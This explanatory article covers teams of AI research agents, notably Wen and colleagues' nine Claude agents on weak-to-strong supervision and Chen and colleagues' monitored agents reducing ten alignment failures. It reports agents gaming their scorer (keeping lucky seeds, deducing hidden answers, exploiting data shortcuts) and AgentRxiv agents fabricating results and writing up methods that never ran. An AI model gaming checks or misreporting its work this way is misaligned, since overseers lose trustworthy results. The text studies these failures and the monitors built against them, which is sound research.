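# Automated AI research agents: how teams of language models run, share and critique experiments

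## What a team of AI research agents is

A research agent is a language model that can write and run code, read the results and decide its next step over many hours. An agent team is several research agents working on the same problem at the same time, whether or not anyone directs them. Each member runs experiments, posts results and code where the others can read them, and builds on what the others found. The members are often copies of one model, so they start with the same knowledge and habits.

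Teams of research agents are attractive because their labour is cheap. Wen, Qiu and colleagues built such a team from Anthropic's model Claude. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they argue that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Whether that works depends on whether the agents avoid repeating each other's work and whether someone can tell good results from bad ones.

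Single research agents are already routine at the leading AI companies. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's November report on its own researchers, found that in October agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention, up from 23% in March. Researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise may not be due only to better agents. Success also varied widely by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). More than two thirds of the researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), but agents working on unrelated tasks at the same time are not a team.

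### One agent, one cycle

Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, is about the smallest complete example of a research agent. The agent's task is to train a small language model as well as possible in five minutes. A human writes a page of instructions. One file prepares the data and measures the result, and the agent does not change it. The agent may change anything in a second file, which contains the model and its training program.

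The agent reads the current program and the earlier results and proposes a change, such as a different learning rate or an extra layer. It edits the code and starts a training run, which always stops after five minutes. It then checks the score, which is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text outside its training data, so lower is better. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change as a commit (a saved version in Git, the version-control software) and builds on it. If not, it goes back to the last good version and tries something else. At this rate, it can run about 12 experiments an hour and roughly 100 in a night, according to Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*.

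This is called hill-climbing, which means improving a score by making repeated small changes and keeping those that help. Fixing each run at five minutes makes very different changes comparable, but it also limits what the agent can find, because a change that only helps in a longer training run will look like a failure.

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, a single training run can take close to two hours, so an agent has good reason to analyse the data or try an idea on a small scale first. How much of this the agent decides for itself depends on its scaffold, the software and instructions that give the model tools, memory and, in some designs, a fixed order of work. Wen and colleagues left the order open because human-written workflows often made the agents do worse in preliminary experiments.

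### What changes when agents share

When several copies of an agent work on one problem, each still runs its own cycle, usually in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where it cannot break the others' work. The agents share a forum, where they can all read and post written findings, and a code store, which holds versions of programs so that one agent can continue another's work. Wen and colleagues keep these records outside the sandboxes, so that no agent deletes them by accident.

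In a team, an agent also reads before it proposes anything and posts once it has a result. *Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent reads a summary of the shared record, picks an earlier contribution to build on, runs its experiment, publishes the result, and reads the summary again.

It helps to keep both the notes and the best programs. Suppose an agent posts that dropping the least reliable training examples raised the score. Another agent with only the note has to guess the cut-off and any other missing details. With the code, it can start from the exact program and change one thing. But a collection of the best programs doesn't show what failed or why, which a note can record. Zhang and colleagues similarly criticize leaderboards for leaving out failed attempts, unchecked claims and anything nobody has tried.

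Sharing results has drawbacks. If all the agents read the same ranking, they tend to start from the same leading result, and the record fills up with variations on one idea. Mistaken findings also spread as fast as sound ones. And agents can usually read only finished work, so two of them may run the same experiment at the same time.

### Who picks the next experiment

In a centrally planned team, one program or agent breaks up the problem, hands out the parts and collects the results. In Google's 2025 AI co-scientist, for example, a supervisor agent assigns work to specialised agents. In a decentralised team, the members read the shared record and choose what to work on themselves, as in Agora.

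A planner can stop two agents from running the same experiment and can assign an agent to an unpopular line of research. But its misjudgements affect the whole team, and it has to keep up with every agent's findings. A decentralised team avoids that bottleneck, and agents can join or leave without anyone revising the plan, but nobody ensures that unpopular lines of research are explored.

In one intermediate arrangement, a human starts each agent on a different direction (a broad family of methods, such as filtering the training data) and then leaves it alone. Wen and colleagues compared this with giving the agents no directions.

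### Problems with a score and problems without

On a scored problem, an evaluator gives every attempt a number. Wen and colleagues call such problems "outcome-gradable". A problem is unscored if no agreed number measures what a result is worth, so somebody has to judge it. For example, somebody trying to explain why a model refuses harmless requests has to judge which explanation is deeper or better supported.

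Whether results can be scored largely decides how fast an agent can repeat its research cycle. With a score, the agent only has to compare two numbers, which it can do a hundred times a night. Without one, a person, a reviewing model or another agent has to read the work. Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *AI-Research Agents in the Wild*, catalogued 139 public code repositories connected with research agents. Of the 92 that compare candidate results, 85 use a single number. The other 47 should not be counted as agents working without a score, since the catalogue also includes libraries, benchmarks and reading lists. Among 25 newly added repositories, they also looked for systems that produce open-ended work in cycles of under ten minutes. They found none based on measured times and two based on configured time limits.

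An agent given a score to improve may engage in reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that does not serve its purpose. The agent in Autoresearch, for example, could raise its score immediately by rewriting the evaluator, which is a good reason to prevent it from editing that file. Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin include editable evaluation code in their catalogue of failures, but their evidence is a single repository, whose documentation describes both the cheating and the fix.

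Luck is a less obvious problem. An agent that tries a hundred changes against the same test data will keep some that helped only by chance. The usual check is whether a gain also appears on a held-out test, meaning data or a benchmark that the agents never get to use.

### From The AI Scientist to Autoresearch

In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented The AI Scientist, an early attempt to automate the production of a machine learning paper from start to finish. It came up with an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiments, wrote the paper and graded it with an automated reviewer. The project later got a paper into a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. But systems of that generation mostly worked in isolation, and Schmidgall and Moor (2025) set out to connect them in *AgentRxiv*.

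AgentRxiv, from March 2025, is a preprint server for agents, a searchable collection of reports that any connected "laboratory" can read as soon as another uploads them. A laboratory is a small group of agents with job titles such as postdoc and professor. The agents review the literature, run experiments and then write a report. Schmidgall and Moor had them look for prompting techniques that would raise the accuracy of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model initially scored 70.2%. One laboratory, writing 40 papers in a row, raised the score to 78.2%, while three laboratories sharing their reports raised it to 79.8%, a relative gain of 13.7% over the initial score.

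The 13.7% gain is weaker evidence for teamwork than it looks, because one laboratory achieves most of it alone. Three laboratories together score 1.6 points higher, which is eight problems out of 500. They also wrote 120 papers between them, and the best of 120 scores tends to beat the best of 40 even if the laboratories share nothing. Averages are a fairer comparison and show a smaller gap, with 78.7% across the three laboratories and 77.4% across three further solo runs.

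The single laboratory's results are a better argument for a shared record. When it could not read its own earlier papers, its score stalled at around 73.4% to 73.8%, more than four points below what it reached with them. Some of its gain may also be luck, because it chose techniques by their score on the same problems used for the final figure. But its best technique also raised GPT-4o mini's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 63.1% to 70.8%, so luck does not explain all of the gain.

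The three laboratories reached 76.2% sooner than the single laboratory, after seven papers instead of 23. The seven seem to be per laboratory, which would make about 21 papers in all and hardly less work. The full run cost $279.60, compared with $92.00 for the single laboratory, and part of the money went on overlapping experiments.

The agents also made up results. A routine for repairing broken code sometimes deleted the core of a method to remove an error, and some programs printed realistic accuracies without running an experiment. Schmidgall and Moor checked the code and its output by hand before they reported any accuracy. Because the order of work was fixed, the agent could not go back and revise the plan when OpenAI's interface rejected a setting that a proposed method relied on. It removed the setting and wrote the paper as if the method had run.

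The laboratories ran on o3-mini, a model far behind those of late 2026, so its failure rates are no guide to current agents. The idea of a shared record has lasted better than the job titles. Autoresearch dropped both the job titles and the papers, and uses a single agent that edits one file to improve one number. Builders of agent teams have since used it as a baseline.

### Counting the directions a team is pursuing

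Schmidgall and Moor described the overlap between their laboratories only as occasional. To measure it, one first sorts the agents' ideas into directions, then looks at how evenly the agents spread over them. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the ideas into eleven families of methods, such as self-training, data filtering and ensembles.

Simply counting the occupied directions does not work well. Take nine agents. In one team three agents work on each of three directions; in another, seven crowd into one direction and the remaining two have a direction each. Both teams occupy three directions, but the second is close to being a team with one idea. Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory, picks up the difference:

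H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of agents in a direction, and the sum runs over all occupied directions. The result, in bits, is zero when every agent is in the same direction. For a given number of directions, it is highest when they all have equal shares.

For the 3-3-3 team, every share is 1/3, so H = log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. For the 7-1-1 team, the large group contributes 7/9 × log₂(9/7), about 0.28, and each lone agent contributes 1/9 × log₂ 9, about 0.35. The total is 0.99 bits.

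Entropy is easier to picture when converted from bits to an effective number of directions, 2^H, which is the number of equally popular directions that would give the same entropy. The 3-3-3 team has 3 effective directions and the 7-1-1 team has about 2. Nine agents can reach at most 9 effective directions, or 3.17 bits, when each works in a different direction. Zhang and colleagues use the same measure in Agora, with natural logarithms and powers of e, which gives the same count, but they apply it to shares of posted contributions rather than shares of agents.

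The effective number depends on how finely ideas are sorted, because broad categories merge different ideas and narrow ones split versions of the same idea. Agora groups contributions by the similarity of their written descriptions. Its default threshold kept near-identical experiments apart because their descriptions quoted different scores, so Zhang and colleagues loosened it for their main run. Effective numbers from two systems that sort differently are therefore not comparable. Entropy also doesn't measure quality, so nine agents working on nine hopeless ideas would get the highest possible value.

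In a small team, a single agent can also change the figure a lot. If one of the seven agents in the 7-1-1 team switches to a new direction, the effective number rises from about 2 to nearly 3. Wen and colleagues dropped the late stretches of their runs in which fewer than five agents were still working, and put confidence bands around the rest. The figure is most useful for following the trend within one team under one way of sorting. The entropy falls when parallel agents drift into the same few directions. This is idea collapse, which Wen and colleagues observed in their own agents and call entropy collapse.

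## Nine Claude agents on one scored problem

Wen and colleagues observed idea collapse in teams of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on a problem from alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. They call these agents Automated Alignment Researchers, or AARs. In five days, the better of two teams reached 0.97 on a scale where two human researchers had reached 0.23. How much this difference matters depends on what the score measures and how freely the agents could check their scores.

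### A weak teacher and a strong student

Companies train today's models partly on human ratings of their answers, which helps as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, people may no longer be able to tell whether it did what they asked. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed studying that situation with existing models, using a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the smarter model being supervised.

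The researchers first create the weak teacher by fine-tuning the small model, or training it a little further, on examples of the task with correct answers. The teacher then labels a fresh set of examples and gets some of them wrong. The larger model, the strong student, trains on these labels. For comparison, the researchers also train a copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, roughly what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

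A student that trains on faulty labels could simply learn the faults. But a large model has usually picked up a lot about the task before this training starts, and the labels may only have to show it which part of its knowledge to use. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, students beat their teachers in nearly every setting. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, expresses how far a student gets:

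PGR = (method − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Each term is an accuracy on the same test. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% has recovered 5 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.25. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its teacher scores below 0. With these invented figures, the humans' 0.23 would be an accuracy of 64.6%, and the agents' 0.97 would be 79.4%.

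A change in accuracy moves PGR more when the gap between teacher and ceiling is smaller. One point of accuracy is worth 0.05 when the gap is 20 points and 0.2 when it is 5, so with a small gap, a minor fluctuation can look like a real improvement.

Recovery varied a lot by task in the original experiments. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Recovery rose to nearly 80% when they changed the training to reinforce the student's own confident predictions, even when these contradicted the teacher's labels. But students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Wen and colleagues gave their agents this harder kind of task.

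Burns and colleagues also give two reasons the analogy may make supervision look easier than it will be. Future models will know human behaviour very well, so they may easily imitate a human supervisor's mistakes, whereas today's large models may not be good at imitating the mistakes of small ones. Today's models have also read a great deal of human-level work, so getting human-level performance out of them may be easier than getting superhuman performance out of a later model. A PGR of 1 would therefore be good evidence that one particular model can supervise another, but weaker evidence that humans can supervise something smarter than themselves.

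### The laboratory

The teacher in Wen and colleagues' experiment was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about four billion. Both models are openly available. According to Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the gap between the two models is large, the small one does better than chance, and both are quick to train.

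Wen and colleagues built three datasets of questions with two possible answers each. In the chat data, the model has to pick the better of two replies to a user. In the maths and coding data, it has to judge whether a solution or a program is correct. Each dataset has one part for training the teacher, one for training the student, and two for testing, one similar to the training data and one different. For chat, the different test set comes from separate collections of replies. For maths, it uses problems from the AIME, an American competition, and for coding, harder problems than those in training.

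Wen and colleagues also tried to remove patterns that would give the answers away. In the coding data, for example, right and wrong programs are equally common at every level of difficulty, so a model can't score well by labelling every solution to a hard problem wrong. This only partly worked. Agents found so many shortcuts in the maths and coding tasks that the researchers used only the chat data for hill-climbing and kept the other two to check whether methods transfer.

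Besides the shared forum and code store, every agent had the code for the methods that the humans had tuned, and functions for training and running models. The agents' sandboxes contained no correct labels. To test a method, an agent sent its predictions for the test questions to a remote scorer, which held the answers and returned a PGR. Agents could submit predictions as often as they liked.

### How fair is 0.97 against 0.23?

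The nine agents reached a score of 0.97 after 800 agent-hours, or about 89 hours each. The language models and training runs cost roughly $18,000, or about $22 per agent-hour.

The human figure of 0.23 is the best result that two of the paper's authors got after spending seven days tuning four earlier methods. The simplest trains the student on all of the teacher's labels, and a variant keeps only the labels the teacher is confident about. Another, unsupervised elicitation, relies on the student's own judgements instead of labels. The last trains the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge better.

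The human researchers tuned known methods, while the agents started with the researchers' implementations and could invent and combine methods. The result shows how much a team of agents could add to a week of competent tuning, but it doesn't show that the agents would beat two researchers with the same freedom and head start.

The agents also had more working time. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours, compared with the agents' 800. Their costs were probably closer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid human researchers $150 an hour in a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. At that rate, 112 hours of work would cost $16,800 excluding computing, close to the agents' total cost.

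The unlimited submissions are a more serious problem. The chat test was hidden from the agents, but they received a score on it after every attempt and used that score to decide what to do next. Wen and colleagues themselves describe the test as essentially a validation set, meaning data for choosing between methods rather than for a final examination. Hiding the questions does not fix this. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) explains that once the choice of a model depends on feedback from a test, the model and the test are no longer independent, so the usual statistical guarantees about how close a test score is to the true accuracy no longer apply directly.

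To estimate roughly how much luck could contribute, suppose the gap is again 20 points, the test has 2,000 questions, and an agent trains 1,000 students that would each get 70% right in the long run. Chance moves each measured accuracy by about one point in either direction. The luckiest of the 1,000 would score about 3.3 points too high, which adds roughly 0.17 to its PGR. Picking the luckiest run once would therefore account for less than a quarter of the actual difference of 0.74, although luck can build up further if an agent selects repeatedly, starting each time from the last lucky winner.

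Experience with public benchmarks is also fairly reassuring. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* cites an analysis of more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model. The analysis found little severe overfitting from ordinary use of the leaderboards. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a study of machine learning research agents, starts from the observation that heavily reused benchmarks often stay useful for longer than worst-case theory suggests. When researchers collected fresh test questions for well-known benchmarks, models were less accurate on them, but newer models kept most of their improvement over older ones.

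By that precedent, 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, and the agents' best method is probably still much better than the baselines. But the precedent comes from people who mostly submitted honest attempts, which Wen and colleagues' agents did not always do.

### How the agents gamed the score

Some agents looked for patterns in the data that happened to correlate with the right answer. On the maths data, one agent found a pattern that was usually correct and had the student follow it instead of the teacher. On the coding data, agents learned to recognise which programs came from the same source and which sources tended to be right. Other agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. The experiment is meant to imitate a case where the supervisor cannot check the answer, so running the programs would not work there.

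Agents also exploited the scorer. Some trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the run that scored best, and used it to train the next generation. Some worked out a few of the hidden answers from how the score changed with their submissions. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others.

According to Anthropic, the researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries, so the 0.97 should not depend on any of the tricks they knew about. Some hacks are easy to recognise from the code. Repeated runs are harder to police, because trying several random starting points is also normal practice in machine learning, and it is hard to say how many attempts amount to cheating.

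Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed the hacks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any limit loose enough to be practical, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same hacks came back. An agent can do most of the preparation in its sandbox and submit only when the feedback will be most useful. Some hacks hardly need the scorer, such as exploiting a giveaway pattern in the maths data or running the programs in the coding data. A limit of ten would also remove most of the feedback that makes hill-climbing fast.

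Another option is to make each reply less informative. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* describes Blum and Hardt's observation that a leaderboard only has to track the best score so far, not score every submission accurately. Scoring this way would make it harder to learn hidden answers from small changes in the score, but it would not stop agents from exploiting patterns in the data. Wen and colleagues conclude that researchers should test the agents' ideas on entirely separate datasets, and Anthropic adds that people need to inspect the methods as well as the results.

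### EM Posterior, step by step

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with scores from 0.62 to 0.93. Most are simple. One that scored 0.68 trains the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher is most sure about, and then on all of them at half the learning rate. EM Posterior, which scored 0.78, is more elaborate but uses a familiar idea. It estimates how unreliable the teacher is on each example and corrects the teacher's labels before training on them.

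Before any training, the method has the strong model, which is the student, assign a probability to each of a question's two candidate answers, A and B. It records the margin, log p(A) − log p(B), which is positive when the model gives A the higher probability. The wording of the question and the order of the answers can change these probabilities, so the method repeats the measurement with several phrasings and in both orders. Three phrasings in two orders give six margins per example.

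It then describes each example with four numbers: the teacher's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether the student's preference agrees with the teacher's label. If the margins vary a lot, the student's preference depends on phrasing and is unreliable.

The method next models the teacher's errors by estimating how likely the teacher is to choose A when A is better and when B is better. Both probabilities depend on the four numbers, so the method can treat the teacher as reliable on one kind of example and unreliable on another. It has no correct labels to work from, so it looks for the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable, allowing for the possibility that either answer is correct on each example.

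Bayes' rule then combines the teacher's label with the student's opinion:

P(A is better | teacher's label) ∝ P(teacher's label | A is better) × P(A is better)

The last factor comes from the student's margins. Suppose they imply a 70% chance that A is better, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples, the weight for A is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and the weight for B is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The chance that A is better is then 0.28 / 0.46, or about 61%, so the corrected label leans towards A even though the teacher picked B. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the weights become 0.07 and 0.27, and the chance of A drops to about 21%, so the label leans towards B. If the teacher is right only 50% of the time, the chance of A stays at the student's 70%.

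The method sharpens confident probabilities, softens uncertain ones, and trains the student on the result. The student should then predict better than it did at the start, so the method uses its new predictions to re-estimate the teacher's errors, recomputes the labels and retrains. It does this for two rounds. Statisticians call this alternation expectation-maximisation, which is the "EM" in the name. After training, the student answers questions without these extra steps.

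Wen and colleagues tracked the complexity of the agents' ideas to check whether scores rose simply because agents kept adding tricks. They used Claude's rating of the code, the number of lines of code, and the number of lines in a simplified outline. Complexity rose with PGR early on, then stayed nearly level while PGR kept rising. Agents often removed components one at a time to see which mattered, and so dropped most of the useless ones.

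### Other data and a production model

Testing a method on data that played no part in its discovery is a stronger check than the chat score. Wen and colleagues took two methods found on the chat data, including the one that had scored 0.97, and applied them to the maths and coding data. They let themselves adjust settings such as the learning rate, but not add or remove parts of a method.

The best method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic, and the coding score was still about double the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but made coding results worse. It relies heavily on the student's judgements before training, and the student is much worse at judging programs than maths.

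These figures are better evidence than the 0.97, because no agent could have fitted the methods to the new tests while inventing them. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against correct answers many times, but they guarded against such fitting by keeping their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of the process. In the work by Wen and colleagues, the adjusted settings leave the agents' methods a little room to fit the new data, and two methods on two datasets are a small sample.

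A test with unusual questions from the same dataset would have been less convincing. In maths and coding, methods that exploited giveaway patterns also did well on the tests that were meant to differ from the training data. The competition maths problems and the harder coding problems evidently contained the same patterns that the agents had exploited in the respective training problems.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, with the training systems that Anthropic uses for its products and a different set of chat preferences. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They identify the method as EM Posterior, which had scored 0.78 and was not the agents' best, so the trial leaves open how the best method would do on a large model. Anthropic's announcement, however, calls the tested method the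 agents' "most effective" one, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* accordingly reports that the winning method failed.

Wen and colleagues think the method failed because Sonnet's initial preferences between the answers were too weak to correct many labels. This fits how EM Posterior works. If the student gives A and B equal chances, Bayes' rule returns the teacher's label with a probability equal to the teacher's reliability, so the method does little more than ordinary training on the teacher's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked Sonnet in the wrong way, because they only let it choose A or B with a single token, the unit of text a model produces at each step. Letting it reason first might have brought out clearer preferences, but they did not try that.

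The size of the models may also have influenced which ideas the agents pursued. In the main experiment, approaches that used reinforcement learning or put worked examples into the student's prompt mostly failed because the small models were not capable enough. A team working on small models will tend to discard such ideas, even if they would have worked best on a large model.

### Assigned directions and idea collapse

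The 0.97 came from a team in which each agent had its own short, deliberately vague starting direction. In *Import AI 454*, Clark quotes one example from the paper, which suggests combining weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation. Anthropic says another agent got a hint to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another got a hint to think about reweighting the data.

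Wen and colleagues ran a second team of nine agents without assigning them research directions. This team improved more slowly and ended lower, at almost triple the human baseline according to Anthropic, or somewhat under 0.69. Its agents soon concentrated on a few directions, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The Shannon entropy of the undirected team's ideas fell quickly, while that of the directed team's ideas held up.

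The researchers had made the directed team diverse at the start, so the more informative finding is that it stayed diverse even though every agent could see which of the others was ahead. A vague initial hint was apparently enough to keep agents with identical training and a common forum from all using the same approach.

But the comparison used only one team of each kind. The confidence bands around the entropy curves come from resampling the agents within a team, and those agents had been reading one another's posts, so the bands don't measure how much a second directed team would have differed. The directions may have helped both by spreading the agents out and by passing on a researcher's knowledge of which areas are worth trying. A third team with nine different but randomly chosen directions would help separate these effects. Chen and colleagues later found no benefit from directions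 set by people on other alignment problems, so the advantage does not hold in general.

People chose the problem, built the datasets and the scorer, tuned the baselines that every agent started from, and threw out the hacked entries. Clark therefore goes too far in calling the choice of directions the only meaningful human role in the research. The undirected team also did far better than the baseline without any help with directions.

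### Lessons from the development runs

Wen and colleagues compared directed and undirected teams in the main experiment. Their other advice on organising a team comes from development runs. They saw the same patterns in many of these runs, but they did not test them at full scale and report no scores for them. Anthropic's announcement is firmer about fixed workflows, saying that too much structure badly hurt the agents' progress.

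The researchers tried a workflow in which an agent had to propose an idea, write a plan, write the code, run a quick check, run the full training, analyse the results and start again. This caused trouble when an idea depended on an untested assumption, because the agent still had to proceed to the full training run. Agents without a workflow tended to test the assumption with a small experiment before committing to a full training run. A fixed order of work had caused a related problem in AgentRxiv.

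The agents also performed much worse when Wen and colleagues replaced the vague directions with a large pool of concrete research ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of the ideas were variations on self-training, the same approach that the undirected team had converged on during its run. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced this repetition but did not remove it. Many ideas that sounded principled also failed in practice. An agent with only a vague direction could drop such an idea after the first bad signs, whereas an agent committed to a ready-made idea wasted computing time on it.

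During development, Wen and colleagues also compared ways to choose the next idea. In evolutionary search, a program keeps a collection of ideas, selects some by their PGR and alters them to produce new ones. It can preserve variety by giving extra weight to neglected directions, even if they score poorly. But its only information about how an idea performed is the score. If a training run fails because the updates to the model grow out of control, the program receives a bad PGR and may abandon the whole direction. An agent can read the training log, recognise the fault, lower the learning rate and run the experiment again. Wen and colleagues therefore preferred to let the agents decide, and they expect this approach to improve as models get better at planning and analysing experiments.

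Lastly, Wen and colleagues found that agents searched their teammates' findings best when all the findings were copied into each agent's sandbox, where the agent could open and browse them like any other files. They had first stored the findings in a remote database that agents could search by keyword. They then gave the agents a more flexible remote search tool, but the agents still typed in something like keywords.

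A search only finds what an agent thinks to look for. An agent working on data filtering would probably never search for a note about the order of the two answers, but it may come across the note while browsing and see that it explains a puzzling result. Nine agents write few enough notes for this to work. The advantage of browsing may well shrink in a much larger team, where each agent could read only a small part of what the others had written.

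## Five agents per alignment failure, with methods reviewed before they run

Wen and colleagues gave their agents as little structure as they could. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published a study with much stricter rules, in which an agent had to write a paper about its method and get its code approved before it could train anything. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, with a separate team of five agents for each, whereas Wen's agents had looked for one training method on one dataset.

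*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that people can miss errors when they have to judge the research. Chen and colleagues avoid this danger by choosing failures that public benchmarks already measure, but their results may not carry over to research that only people can judge.

### From the literature review to the leaderboard

A run begins with four "librarian" agents, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6. One surveys general safety training, one looks for methods against the target alignment failure, one studies what causes the failure and how measurements of it can mislead, and one covers recent related work. They add each method they find to a shared survey, with enough detail for another agent to reproduce it. The research agents can add entries later.

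Five research agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, then receive a briefing that defines the failure, names the benchmarks that make up the score, gives the untrained model's result on each, and lists the rules. The briefing contains no test questions. Each agent starts every round in a fresh session and relies on a memory file for what it has tried and how each attempt scored. Its context (the text a model can take in at once) therefore doesn't have to hold days of earlier work.

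In each round, the agent reads the survey and the leaderboard, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and writes a short paper about its first choice. The paper gives the motivation, at least five references, the training objective, the data and the settings. It has no results because the method has not run yet. The system then freezes the text and later posts it with the score, so the agent cannot rewrite its reasoning to fit the outcome. Medical researchers register trial plans in advance for much the same reason. The papers also help people follow the work, since the ten teams proposed 1,601 methods, too many for anyone to inspect by rerunning them.

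Two language-model monitors then check the proposal. One reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data, or that takes training data from the research agent or a larger model. Without this rule, an agent could have Claude write good answers for the small model to copy. That wouldn't help anyone training a model that has no better model to copy from. The other monitor compares the code with the paper and rejects the method if the two differ materially or if the paper leaves out something a reader would need to repeat the run. Approval covers only that version of the code, so any edit requires another review.

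The approved program trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator tests the trained model and returns an overall score, a score for each benchmark, and a pass or fail for general capability. In the weak-to-strong experiment, some agents uncovered hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time. That is harder here because the agent submits a model instead of a list of predictions. The held-out data is stored under a different user account, which the agents don't have permission to read.

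The result goes to the forum with a copy of the code, and the leaderboard ranks it against the team's other methods. The team works for up to 48 hours, stopping earlier if its scores stop improving.

The agents work in a fixed order, which Wen and colleagues had found harmful in their development runs. It probably does less harm here, because a full training run takes half an hour and an agent loses little time by testing a doubtful idea properly. The agent can also change course completely in the next round. But Chen and colleagues did not run the same agents without the fixed order, so we don't know how much harm it does.

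### Why the score is a geometric mean

For each benchmark, the evaluator works out what share of the possible improvement a method has achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is a perfect score of 1. A model that goes from 0.5 to 0.8 has closed 0.6 of the gap. The formula resembles PGR but has a higher ceiling, since a small model may be unable to reach a perfect score.

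Each failure has three to five benchmarks for hill-climbing, and the overall score is the geometric mean of their closed fractions. For three benchmarks, that means multiplying the three fractions and taking the cube root. If a method closes 0.6, 0.6 and 0, the ordinary average is 0.4 but the geometric mean is 0. Raising the last fraction to 0.1 increases the ordinary average only to 0.43, but it increases the geometric mean to 0.33. An agent therefore gains most by working on the benchmark where its method is weakest. The overall score is also zero if the method falls below the baseline on any benchmark.

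This makes some overall scores look worse than the individual results. The best sycophancy method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but only 26% overall, because it did worse on a third.

Chen and colleagues also scored one team on a single benchmark, Open Prompt Injection, which measures whether a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On the two other benchmarks normally used for this failure, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. Three jailbreak teams were each scored on a different single benchmark. Their winning methods improved on the benchmark they were scored on, but the average change on the others was within 0.03 of zero.

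In the prompt injection result, the same narrow method also closed 69% of the gap on InjecAgent, the held-out benchmark for this failure. A method can evidently pass the held-out test and still fail on other versions of the same problem, so one held-out benchmark is a fairly weak check.

### Results on the ten failures

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Target model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
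| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with harmful requests in disguise | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
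| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Adds claims its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to the user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

The percentages don't show which failures are easiest to fix in general, because the benchmarks and models differ from row to row. Each percentage is also the best of many noisy scores, so it is probably a little too high.

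On the held-out benchmarks, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. For each failure, Chen and colleagues then applied whichever leading method had the best held-out score to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. Even the larger models have no more than about 14 billion parameters.

The same selected methods were also tested with Petri, an open-source auditing tool. An auditor model invents a new scenario and talks to the target model for one, three or five turns. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length. This is the best evidence in the main experiment, because the agents never optimised for Petri and nobody used it to choose the methods. However, Claude models served as researchers, code monitor, auditor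 and judge, so they may share blind spots.

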